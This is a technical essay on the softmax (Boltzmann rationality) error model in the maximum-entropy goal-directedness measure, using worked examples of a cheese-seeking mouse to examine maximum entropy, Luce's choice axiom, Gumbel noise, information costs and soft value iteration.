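# The Boltzmann rationality assumption in likelihood-based measures of goal-directedness

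## How a likelihood turns behaviour into a degree of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts in pursuit of a goal. It matters for artificial intelligence because many of the harms that people fear from AI would come from systems that pursue goals. One family of measures counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps an observer predict what it does. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer also has to assume something about how they err. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which an action becomes exponentially more likely as its value to the agent rises.

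A mouse starts each trial in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right, going towards the cheese four times in five. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the mouse a goal-directedness of 0.19, on a scale that for this mouse runs from 0 to 0.69.

### Goals as a means of prediction

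The idea behind that number comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy that people use on each other all the time. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in ways that this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity.

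Predicting behaviour from a goal can succeed to different degrees. Dennett remarked that a player in a typical chess position has a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win often can't predict the exact move, but can rule out most of the legal ones. A measure based on this idea therefore has to score a good probability distribution highly, as well as a correct guess.

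### The recipe

A *state* is the situation in which a choice takes place, here cheese on the left or cheese on the right. An *action* is one of the available choices. The mouse can go left or right, but it is simpler to call these actions "towards" and "away". A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The mouse's policy is 0.8 for towards and 0.2 for away in both states. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how well it achieves the goal, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A *Markov decision process* is a task made of states, actions, utilities, and the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the present state and the action taken. The mouse's task is a Markov decision process with a single decision. If the mouse started several squares from the cheese and chose again at every square, the process would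 involve several decisions.

The measure then takes four steps.

1. Suppose a goal, in the form of a utility function.
2. Derive from it a policy, as a prediction of how an agent with that goal would behave.
3. Score the prediction by the average log-probability it gives to what the system really does.
4. Subtract the score that random choice would have earned as a prediction.

The *log-probability* in step three is the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the action that occurred. It is 0 if the action was predicted with certainty and negative otherwise. Its unit is the *nat*, and a predicted probability of about 0.37 scores −1 nat. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and a long record of behaviour reduces to a sum or an average. Confident predictions that turn out wrong also lower the score sharply. A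 forecaster who gave an event a 1% chance loses 4.6 nats when it happens, while one who gave it a 50% chance loses 0.69.

If you use a policy to predict its own actions, the average log-probability with its sign reversed is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of its randomness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an entropy of 0, and the mouse that goes there 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A mouse that chooses between the two directions by coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two actions.

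Step four deals with a worry that Dennett raised about a lectern. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that desires only to stay where it is, our prediction comes true every time. Dennett replied that this strategy gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. Similarly, if staying put is the lectern's only available action, the *uniform policy*, which picks every available action equally often, also predicts it with certainty, so the subtraction gives zero.

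The match with Dennett is not exact, however. Dennett compared the goal hypothesis with whatever the observer already knew, whereas the score compares it with complete ignorance about which available action will come next. An observer who models the lectern as free to slide left or right as well as to stay has given it three actions, and on that model the lectern earns the maximum of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, for the goal of staying put. So the list of actions is already part of the measurement. (Other baselines are possible; Laurent Orseau and colleagues set the hypothesis of an agent against the hypothesis of a mere device.)

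### Why the second step needs a model of mistakes

Suppose step two allowed only perfect agents. A perfect cheese-seeker goes towards the cheese with probability 1 and away from it with probability 0. Each correct move then scores 0, the best possible score, and each wrong move scores the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A single wrong move makes the whole average minus infinity, so a mouse that goes the wrong way once in ten thousand trials would fit the cheese hypothesis exactly as badly as a mouse that tosses a coin, or one that always runs from the cheese.

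Dennett wrote that the intentional strategy starts with perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He did not say how to revise, and he set aside actual cases of irrationality as especially difficult. But a numerical score requires an *error model*, an assumption about how an agent with a given goal departs from the best action.

MacDermott and colleagues adapted their measure from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the appeal of the field's most popular approach, which models the agent as if it maximised its reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Suboptimal actions then count as random mistakes, and every possible record of behaviour has a probability above zero, which matters a good deal if the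 agents are people.

For a single decision the error model has a simple formula, the *softmax*:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, a′))

Here U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher expected utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, probability shifts towards the better actions, and in the limit of infinite β the agent always picks the best one. A negative β describes an agent that avoids the goal. The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their expected utilities, and equal exp(β × difference). MacDermott and colleagues use this distribution because it is the most random policy that still attains a given expected utility, which gives their measure its name, *maximum entropy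 goal-directedness* (MEG).

Nothing so far fixes β. The measure tries every value and keeps the one that predicts best, so that an agent of any level of competence has a fair chance of fitting. For one decision with n available actions,

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

where the average is over the states the system meets and the actions it takes there.

### The mouse's score

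Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, a difference of 2, so the softmax predicts odds of exp(2β) in favour of going towards the cheese. The mouse's real odds are 4 to 1. Setting exp(2β) = 4 gives β = ln 2, about 0.69, and other values predict the mouse less well:

| β | Predicted probability of "towards" | Average log-probability | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
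| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| ln 2 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 | −0.13 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | −∞ | −∞ |

At the best value of β, the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The uniform policy gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that never missed would be fitted best by β = ∞ and would score 0.69. As the lower rows of the table show, too high a β makes the predictions overconfident, and by β = 2 the cheese hypothesis predicts this mouse worse than a coin flip does. The score at the best fit can't be negative, though, because β = 0, which gives the uniform policy, is always among the candidates.

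MacDermott and colleagues label their policies by expected utility, but the 0.8 they give for this one is its success rate. With utilities of +1 and −1, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The score they calculate is still correct.

A success rate of 80% gives a score of 0.19 nats per trial, only 28% of the maximum of 0.69. A rate of 90% gives a little over half the maximum (0.37), and even 99% falls short of it (0.64). These values make more sense if one reads the score as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as the amount of evidence that the behaviour gives for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Over a hundred trials with eighty successes, the evidence adds up to about 19 nats, so the record is more than 200 million times as probable under the fitted policy as under coin-tossing. This reading also explains why larger tasks can have higher scores. The maximum is ln n for each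 decision, summed over all the decisions, and a longer task provides more chances to gather evidence. The score does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five fits β = −ln 2 and also scores 0.19, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.

An observer who has only a record of behaviour, not the policy itself, can average over the recorded runs instead. MacDermott and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate, which is correct for a fixed β. But fitting β to the same runs counts some luck as goal-directedness. A mouse that chooses by coin toss but happens to reach the cheese in seven of ten runs scores 0.08, although the correct score for its policy is 0.

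### Errors that are not slips

The mouse is an easy case because β, the one adjustable number, only has to match the mouse's success rate, and it always can. Now suppose the grid has a lamp that is on in one trial out of five, and the mouse goes to the cheese whenever the lamp is off and the opposite way whenever it is on. The mouse still succeeds 80% of the time, and its score is still 0.19, because the lamp doesn't change the value of cheese and so doesn't change what the softmax predicts. Yet the mouse never moves at random, and an observer who knew about the lamp could predict every move and gain the full 0.69.

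Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, imagined two gamblers in much this position. Jones bets on a simple pattern in a stream of data and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in the errors and bets on a more complicated pattern. "What you call noise, Jones, is actually pattern," says Brown. Jones keeps to the simple pattern because it is easier to use and also makes money. Dennett thought that both patterns were real, and that seems right for the mouse as well, since its score of 0.19 reflects something true about it. But measuring the *degree* of goal-directedness is harder than betting profitably. If a measure treats every departure from the best action as noise, an agent that has a goal but errs in a regular way may score like an agent that hardly has the goal at all.

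Some evidence suggests that the softmax and human judgement differ here. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, showed people animations of an agent in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one animation, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors, but it uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it will need and gets stuck at the second. Viewers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. Given the same moves, a Boltzmann model assigned less probability to the red gem at that point and more to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Locking itself out would be very unusual for an agent that plans correctly and only occasionally takes a stray step.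 The researchers had designed that animation around a planning mistake, and where the mistakes were stray steps, the Boltzmann model matched the viewers slightly better than the researchers' own richer model did. The task was also to identify the agent's goal rather than measure its degree of goal-directedness, though both use the same likelihood.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a score of this sort measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, and that it conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, that consistent failure may come from limited capability. MacDermott and colleagues grant that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack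 of goal-directedness. They had in mind observers who measure the wrong variables, but an observer with the right variables can still be wrong about how the agent errs. The examples of the lamp mouse and the locked-out agent leave open whether the score measures the pursuit of a goal in general, or only pursuit in which mistakes are random and a mistake is rarer the more utility it loses.

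## Why the model of imperfect choice is a softmax

Statisticians, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have found reasons to model imperfect choice with the softmax. Some concern what an observer should predict, and others concern how agents choose or ought to choose, so they don't all support using the softmax to measure goal-directedness.

### The most random policy with a given expected utility

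MacDermott and colleagues derive the softmax from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. According to this principle, an observer who knows only a few facts about a probability distribution should assume the most random distribution that fits them, because any other would assume information the observer doesn't have. For MEG, the one known fact about the agent is how much utility it achieves on average.

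Suppose that a mouse can go to a piece of cheese (utility 1), a crumb (0) or an empty corner (−1), and that it averages 0.5. Many policies would have that result:

| Policy | Cheese | Crumb | Corner | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the crumb | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Never the corner | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

To find the last policy, let p(a) be the probability of action a and let u be the known average. We want the largest entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), under two conditions: Σ p(a) U(a) = u and Σ p(a) = 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers combines everything into one expression, with a multiplier for each condition:

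L = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + β [Σ p(a) U(a) − u] + μ [Σ p(a) − 1]

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(a) is zero:

−ln p(a) − 1 + β U(a) + μ = 0

and therefore

p(a) = exp(μ − 1) · exp(β U(a))

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the distribution is a softmax. This maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave. In the example, β is 0.83, which makes the cheese 2.3 times as likely as the crumb and the crumb 2.3 times as likely as the corner.

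β is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on utility, and its value is determined by the average utility u. Each achievable average has its own β, so the softmax family covers every level of competence.

The softmax model has only one policy for each level of expected utility. Suppose a mouse's cheese is equally often on the left and the right, and the mouse finds it 80% of the time. If it always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right, its policy has an average entropy of 0.34 nats. If it succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so the maximum entropy policy is the one with equal success rates. In general, the Lagrange step gives the same β in every state, so errors depend only on the utilities at stake.

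That is a sensible prediction for an observer who knows only the goal and the level of success. The observer who computes MEG, however, has the agent's policy or a record of its behaviour, and could know a good deal more. Recall the mouse that runs from the cheese whenever a lamp is on. If we add a condition for how often the mouse goes the wrong way in lamplight, the same Lagrange step puts a second term into the exponent, and the predictions follow the lamp. (The inverse reinforcement learning method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted does use several conditions, one for each feature of the outcome, and reads the multipliers as the agent's utility function.)

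The softmax therefore adds the fewest assumptions if we start from a goal and a level of success. We think this starting point is defensible for this measure, since a goal hypothesis should perhaps get credit only for what follows from the goal. But that is no reason to believe that real agents spread their errors as evenly as the softmax does.

### Odds that do not depend on the menu

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, a condition called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when they are the only options, the ratio should still be two to one after the restaurant adds pasta. Luce proved that under this condition each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of the weights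 of all available options.

To get a softmax in utility from Luce's condition, a measure that starts from a stated utility function also needs the assumption that the odds between two actions depend only on the *difference* in their utilities. An agent that chose in proportion to the square of each payoff would satisfy Luce's condition too. One can write any positive weight as exp(v), but v is then just the logarithm of the weight and need not be linear in utility.

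Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, makes that assumption and shows why it leads to an exponential. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one action over another that is worse by d. Now take three actions, where a is better than b by d₁ and b is better than c by d₂. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c:

ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

It follows that ψ(2) is the square of ψ(1), that ψ(½) is the square root of ψ(1), and that ψ(d) = ψ(1)^d for every fraction d. If better actions are always more likely, ψ is increasing, so the same formula holds for every real d. Setting β = ln ψ(1) gives ψ(d) = exp(βd).

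The argument from IIA needs at least three actions, so it does not imply a softmax for the original mouse, which can only go towards the cheese or away from it. With two actions, any curve that rises with the utility difference is consistent with IIA, as long as the two probabilities sum to 1. The choice of curve hardly matters for this mouse, because the utility difference is always 2 and any curve with adjustable steepness can match its 80% success rate. Even if the difference were sometimes 4, a softmax fitted to the trials where it is 2 would predict 94% success when it is 4, and a curve based on the normal distribution would predict 95%.

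Observers seldom have the data to test the condition. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the classical results assume data on every possible set of options, or on every pair with a separate rule for how the pairs combine, and that real datasets typically cover neither all sets nor all pairs. If a mouse has the same actions available in every trial, an observer can't tell from those trials whether its odds of choosing one action over another would change if the available actions changed.

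Some sensible agents violate IIA. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent unsure of the actions' values samples a value for each from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest sample. Suppose the agent believes that action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and that b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Then a has the higher value in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. Now add an action c that is certainly worth 3. The agent now chooses c instead of a when the samples for a and b are 2 and 0, and its other choices stay the same, so the odds of a over b fall to 2 to 1.

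### Noise in the valuation

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that each option has a fixed value, that people perceive this value with random error, and that they choose whichever option seems best at that moment. He tentatively assumed that the errors were normally distributed. Holman and Marley later found that the model gives exactly Luce's rule if the errors instead follow a *Gumbel distribution* (also known as the double exponential).

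Suppose each action's apparent value is its true value v plus an independent error from a standard Gumbel distribution, so the probability that an error is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that every action in a group has an apparent value below x is the product of the separate probabilities, exp(−e^(−x) · Σ exp(v)). The highest apparent value in the group therefore has the same distribution as the apparent value of a single action with true value ln Σ exp(v). Because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, the odds that an action appears better than all the others are exp(v) to the sum of the others' exp(v). These odds give the softmax, with a β that falls as the noise grows.

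In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) proved that, among independent errors with a common distribution, only Gumbel errors fit Luce's rule when people choose among three options as well as two. Other distributions fit equally well if people choose only between pairs. Yellott also found a weaker condition that singles out the Gumbel. Suppose a subject chooses a drink from a table with k identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same for any k. Among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

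Pitis suggests that an agent which repeatedly picks the highest of several noisy estimates might have roughly Gumbel errors, because the Gumbel is one of the possible limiting distributions for the largest of many random draws. Making that argument exact for a task with many steps would take a justified model of the noise, which Pitis leaves open. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for the Gumbel. The economist Daniel McFadden did much to make the softmax model a standard tool, which economists call the multinomial logit. But in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he warned that researchers could use or misuse it without any foundation in a theory of choice.

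For measuring goal-directedness, the assumption that errors are independent is probably a bigger one than the assumed shape of their distribution. Thurstone's agent makes a new, independent error at each choice, but the lamp mouse makes the same mistake whenever the lamp is on, and an agent with a false belief about the maze will misjudge the same route every day.

### The price of thinking

Errors may also come from economy. An agent that finds it costly to work out the best action might do well to stop short of certainty. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a change from an initial distribution over actions, p₀, to a final one, p, and charge the agent for the change. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add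 up, and that less probable events cost more. The cost then has to be −(1/β) times the logarithm of the probability. An agent that maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p₀(a)]

chooses each action with a probability proportional to p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)). If p₀ is uniform, this is the ordinary softmax. A high β now means that thinking is cheap.

Ortega and Braun note that the mathematics has two interpretations. Maximising entropy with expected utility fixed gives an observer's best estimate of a policy, while maximising expected utility with entropy fixed gives the best policy for an agent of limited capacity. A likelihood-based score could use either interpretation, but only the account of limited capacity would explain why agents with goals make softmax errors.

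An old objection to such explanations is that finding the best trade-off between utility and effort is harder than the problem the agent wanted to avoid. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent need not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, then takes the best option it has found.

An agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best one doesn't generally follow a softmax. If the mouse draws two options from the cheese, the crumb and the corner, with repeats allowed, it ends up with the cheese five times in nine, the crumb three times and the corner once. These numbers depend only on how the options rank. If the crumb were nearly as good as the cheese, a softmax would make the two nearly equally likely, but the mouse would still take the cheese five times in nine. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between this kind of search and a softmax shrinks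 exponentially as the number of draws and β rise together. But with many draws, both almost always give the best option, so we can learn little about mistakes from the theorem.

They also mention *diffusion-to-bound* models, in which evidence about two options accumulates as a random walk until it reaches a threshold and the agent decides. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of a softmax, with a higher threshold corresponding to a higher β. Psychologists and neuroscientists widely use these models to explain choices and reaction times. This is perhaps the best support for the softmax as a description of real errors, but it concerns only choices between two options.

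In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent gives up some payoff to learn what the actions are worth. It starts with beliefs about the payoffs and can gather any information about them, but λ is subtracted from its payoff for each nat by which its uncertainty falls. (The deduction is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions it would have to ask.) If it gathers the information that maximizes its expected payoff after the deduction, it chooses action i with a probability proportional to P⁰ᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ), where vᵢ is the true payoff and P⁰ᵢ is how often the agent takes that action across all situations. If the actions are interchangeable before the agent investigates, the weights P⁰ are equal and cancel, leaving a softmax with β = 1/λ.

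The mouse's left and right are interchangeable in this way, because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If each nat of information reduces the mouse's utility by 1.44 units, a mouse that gathers information optimally will go toward the cheese exactly 80% of the time. It gathers 0.19 nats, the same as its MEG. In this task, then, one can read MEG as the amount of information about the cheese's position that the mouse uses.

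The agreement disappears if the cheese is on the left in 90% of trials. With the same penalty on information, the mouse's best plan is to go left every time without looking. It succeeds 90% of the time, but its MEG is 0.37. It fails whenever the cheese is on the right, so an observer who knew its habit could predict every mistake. An agent that optimally balances success against the penalty on information can therefore make systematic errors, and Matějka and McKay's derivation supports the ordinary softmax only if the agent has no reason to favour an action in advance.

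These agents can also break IIA. Suppose one action yields 0 in a likely state and 1 in an unlikely state, while another always yields ½. An agent may take the safe action without investigating which state holds. Now add a third action with a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. The agent now has reason to investigate, and if it learns that it is probably in the unlikely state, it may take the first action. Adding the third action has raised the first action's probability from zero, which Matějka and McKay note is impossible in any model of Thurstone's general type.

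### Axioms for designing an agent

Pitis gives the softmax a different role, as a rule that a designer might choose for an artificial agent. That choice is hard to justify under standard expected utility theory, which assigns no value to randomness. A random choice between two actions is worth the average of their values, so giving any probability to the worse one lowers the expected utility. Yet many methods in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, add a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness.

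The solution that Pitis proposes is to separate chance from choice. The usual axioms of expected utility apply to lotteries that the environment runs. Different axioms apply where the agent itself selects an action:

- The odds between two actions depend only on their difference in value, and the better action is more likely.
- Improving an action never lowers the value of the set of actions.
- The probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the set would lose without it.

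If there are at least three actions, and the usual rules for combining values also hold for states where the agent still has to choose, these axioms imply that the policy is a softmax and that the bonus is exactly the policy's entropy divided by β. They also yield the soft Bellman equation, which extends the rule to tasks with many steps. The result depends heavily on the axiom about lost value, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. Under it, removing an action that the agent takes with probability p lowers the value by −(1/β) ln(1 − p). If two actions are each worth 1, having both is worth 1 + (ln 2)/β, because the agent values being able to choose.

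Pitis contrasts this approach with that of Luce, who wanted to model human choice. Pitis's axioms prescribe what an agent should do, and they assume that choice has value. A designer who accepts them has good reason to build a softmax agent. Someone measuring the goal-directedness of a mouse, or of a system someone else trained, has no such reason to model it as a softmax agent, unless its training used an entropy bonus and so aimed at a softmax.

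Pitis takes the convergence of independent arguments on the same formula as evidence of its structural importance. That may be right, but the arguments are less independent than they look. Luce and Pitis both assume IIA, and Gumbel noise is equivalent to IIA in Thurstone's setting. The arguments from maximum entropy and from the cost of information both optimise a quantity that includes Shannon entropy or a closely related measure. Even if the formula is central to mathematics and economics, it may not describe how a particular agent fails.

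### Splitting one action into nine

A well-known objection to IIA comes from the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. In the usual version of the example, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. IIA requires the odds between the first bus and the train to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. The probability of going by bus therefore rises from one half to two thirds, though it would make more sense for the train to keep its half and each bus to get one quarter.

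The same thing happens to the mouse. Suppose we list nine versions of "away" that all lead to missing the cheese, and the mouse still reaches the cheese 80% of the time. To match this, the softmax must make "towards" 36 times as likely as any single version of "away", so the best β rises from ln 2 to ln 6. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/9) = −0.94. For a uniformly random choice among the ten actions, it is −ln 10 = −2.30. The score is the difference, 1.36 nats, up from 0.19, although the mouse reaches the cheese just as often as before. Expressing the score as a share of its maximum doesn't help, because that share also rises, from 28% to 59%.

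For a single decision that either succeeds or fails, the score depends only on the agent's success rate q and the success rate c of random choice:

MEG = q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − c)]

Splitting an action changes c. Here is the same mouse, with q = 0.8, under four descriptions of its options:

| Versions of "towards" | Versions of "away" | Random success rate | Best β | Score | Score of a mouse that never misses |
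|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 1.79 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | −0.41 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

With four versions of "towards", the mouse does exactly as well as chance, so its goal-directedness is zero. With nine, the best-fitting β is negative, so the mouse counts as avoiding the cheese even though it reaches it four times in five. If we split both actions into the same number of versions, as with Yellott's cups of coffee and tea, the random success rate stays at 50% and the score stays at 0.19.

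Whether the rise to 1.36 is a mistake depends on what the nine versions are. If they are nine separate tunnels, and a random mouse would take each as often as the one with the cheese, then succeeding 80% of the time is more impressive than it was with one wrong tunnel, and the score should be higher. If they are nine ways for the mouse to place its feet while walking in the same direction, nothing relevant to the cheese has changed, so the score should stay the same. The formula gives 1.36 in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on how finely one describes the decisions. The lectern in the previous section, which counted as having a goal once we gave it the option of sliding, is an extreme example.

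Economists have ways to deal with similar options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a model that avoids it by allowing the errors for different options to be correlated. A traveller who overrates the red bus would then tend to overrate the blue bus too.

The *nested logit*, which Pitis recommends, sorts the actions into groups of similar ones. The agent picks a group and then an action within it, with a softmax at each stage. Let β_w be the inverse temperature within a group and β_b the one between groups. The weight of a group is

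[Σ exp(β_w · U(a))]^(β_b/β_w)

where the sum runs over the actions in the group. If the two temperatures are equal, we are back at the ordinary softmax. If β_b is half of β_w, the nine versions of "away" count as three, and as β_b/β_w approaches zero they count as one.

To bring the mouse's score back to 0.19, the random baseline would have to change as well as the error model. The fitted softmax already predicts the right success rate of 80%, because β can adjust to the longer list. The inflation comes from the baseline, which takes "towards" only one time in ten. If the baseline also chooses between the groups before it chooses an action, "towards" has a probability of ½ and each version of "away" has 1/18. The baseline's average log-probability then rises from −2.30 to −1.13, and the score is 0.19 again. In Ortega and Braun's terms, this is a change of p₀. They regard the freedom to change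 p₀ and β along with the set of options as an advantage of their formula over Luce's.

The softmax itself causes errors when a single β is used for trials with different lists of options. Suppose that half the trials list one version of "away" and half list nine, and that the mouse succeeds 80% of the time in both. The best single β predicts 94% success with the short list and 66% with the long one. Its average score is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.78 if each list had its own β. A nested logit that counts the nine versions as one predicts 80% for both lists.

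An observer still has to decide which actions to count as the same. Matějka and McKay's agent treats two actions as one if it knows that they always have the same payoff, but an outside observer may not know what the agent knows. In an example from Pitis, a language model can choose among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%, but only 50% if we treat them as one response. There is no sharp boundary between a paraphrase and a different answer, so the grouping is a matter of judgement, and two careful observers could group the responses differently and measure different degrees of goal-directedness in the same model.

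## Planning over many steps and choosing the temperature

Most goals take more than one decision to reach. If the mouse starts several squares from the cheese, the value of its first step depends on where it goes next. The error model therefore has to cover later choices, and it also needs a value for β. MacDermott and colleagues handle the later choices with a recursion and set β by fitting it to the agent.

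### Working backwards from the last decision

The last decision of a task is the easy one, because nothing comes after it. An action's value there is its expected utility, and the softmax applies as before. *Soft value iteration* extends this to earlier decisions by working backwards from the end. If s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, then

Q(s, a) = expected value of [U(s, a) + V(s′)]

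V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where the sum runs over the available actions and V is 0 after the last decision. Q is the *soft Q-function*, V is the *soft value* of a state, and π_β is the *soft-optimal policy*. With the largest Q in place of the second line, this would be ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the true one as β grows.

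The recursion repeats the maximum entropy argument at each step. At the last decision, the softmax maximises entropy plus β times expected utility, and the maximum it reaches is βV. One decision earlier, an action brings its own utility and also leads to a state from which the agent can still gain both utility and entropy. V(s′) measures how much. The same calculation therefore applies with Q in place of U, and so on back to the start. (Pitis reaches the same recursion from axioms about choice.)

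Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proved the general result in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A recursion of this form finds the policy with the greatest *causal entropy* among all policies that match certain observed averages. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by then. MacDermott and colleagues apply the theorem with expected utility as the only average. For every attainable expected utility, exactly one of the policies that attain it then has the greatest causal entropy, and that policy is soft-optimal for some β.

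The word "causal" matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an expected utility of 0, so the soft-optimal policy picks each half the time. A simpler method gives each complete course of events a weight equal to its probability times exp(β × utility). At β = 1, the gamble's two outcomes have a combined weight of 3.76, against 1 for the sure thing, so this method predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time. It also implies that 98% of gambles yield +2. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the simpler method in effect lets the agent accept a penalty in exchange for better luck, and an agent that could do so would seek risk.

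Ziebart and colleagues also proved that their predictor has the smallest worst-case loss of any predictor given only the averages and how the environment works. The loss is measured by the log-probability of what the agent does, so the guarantee suits a score based on log-probabilities. In one test, they used five demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, which random noise in the controls made imperfect. A method that assumed the demonstrations were optimal produced a controller that flew badly, while the controller learned with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. But the model was built for this kind of random error, and the test didn't include pilots with bad habits.

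### One excellent path or two good ones

*Bayesian inverse planning* infers an agent's goal from how probable each candidate goal would make its behaviour. It often uses a simpler extension of the softmax to many steps, a *plain softmax* over optimal values. The agent may choose a suboptimal action now, but the value of each action is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from then on.

Suppose an agent first chooses between A and B. A leads to a second choice between +1 and −9, and B leads to one between two actions both worth 0.5. The best outcome is 1 after A and 0.5 after B, so at β = 0.5 a plain softmax picks A 56% of the time. At the same β, the soft-optimal policy picks B 61% of the time.

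The easiest way to see why is to look at complete paths. In a task without chance, as Gleave and Toyer show, the soft-optimal policy gives each path a probability proportional to exp(β × its total utility):

| Path | Utility | Weight at β = 0.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the good action | 1 | 1.65 | 39.0% |
| A, then the bad action | −9 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| B, then one action | 0.5 | 1.28 | 30.4% |
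| B, then the other action | 0.5 | 1.28 | 30.4% |

B is favored because it has two decent paths and A has only one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) interprets demonstrations given to a robot using a similar rule, in which the probability of a motion falls exponentially as its cost rises.

The soft-optimal policy here has an expected utility of 0.67 and a total entropy of 1.11 nats. A plain softmax with the same expected utility, which requires β = 0.39, has a lower entropy of 1.05 nats, as the theorem of Ziebart and colleagues implies. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a policy that maximises causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability. A plain softmax with positive β always makes the best action the most likely one.

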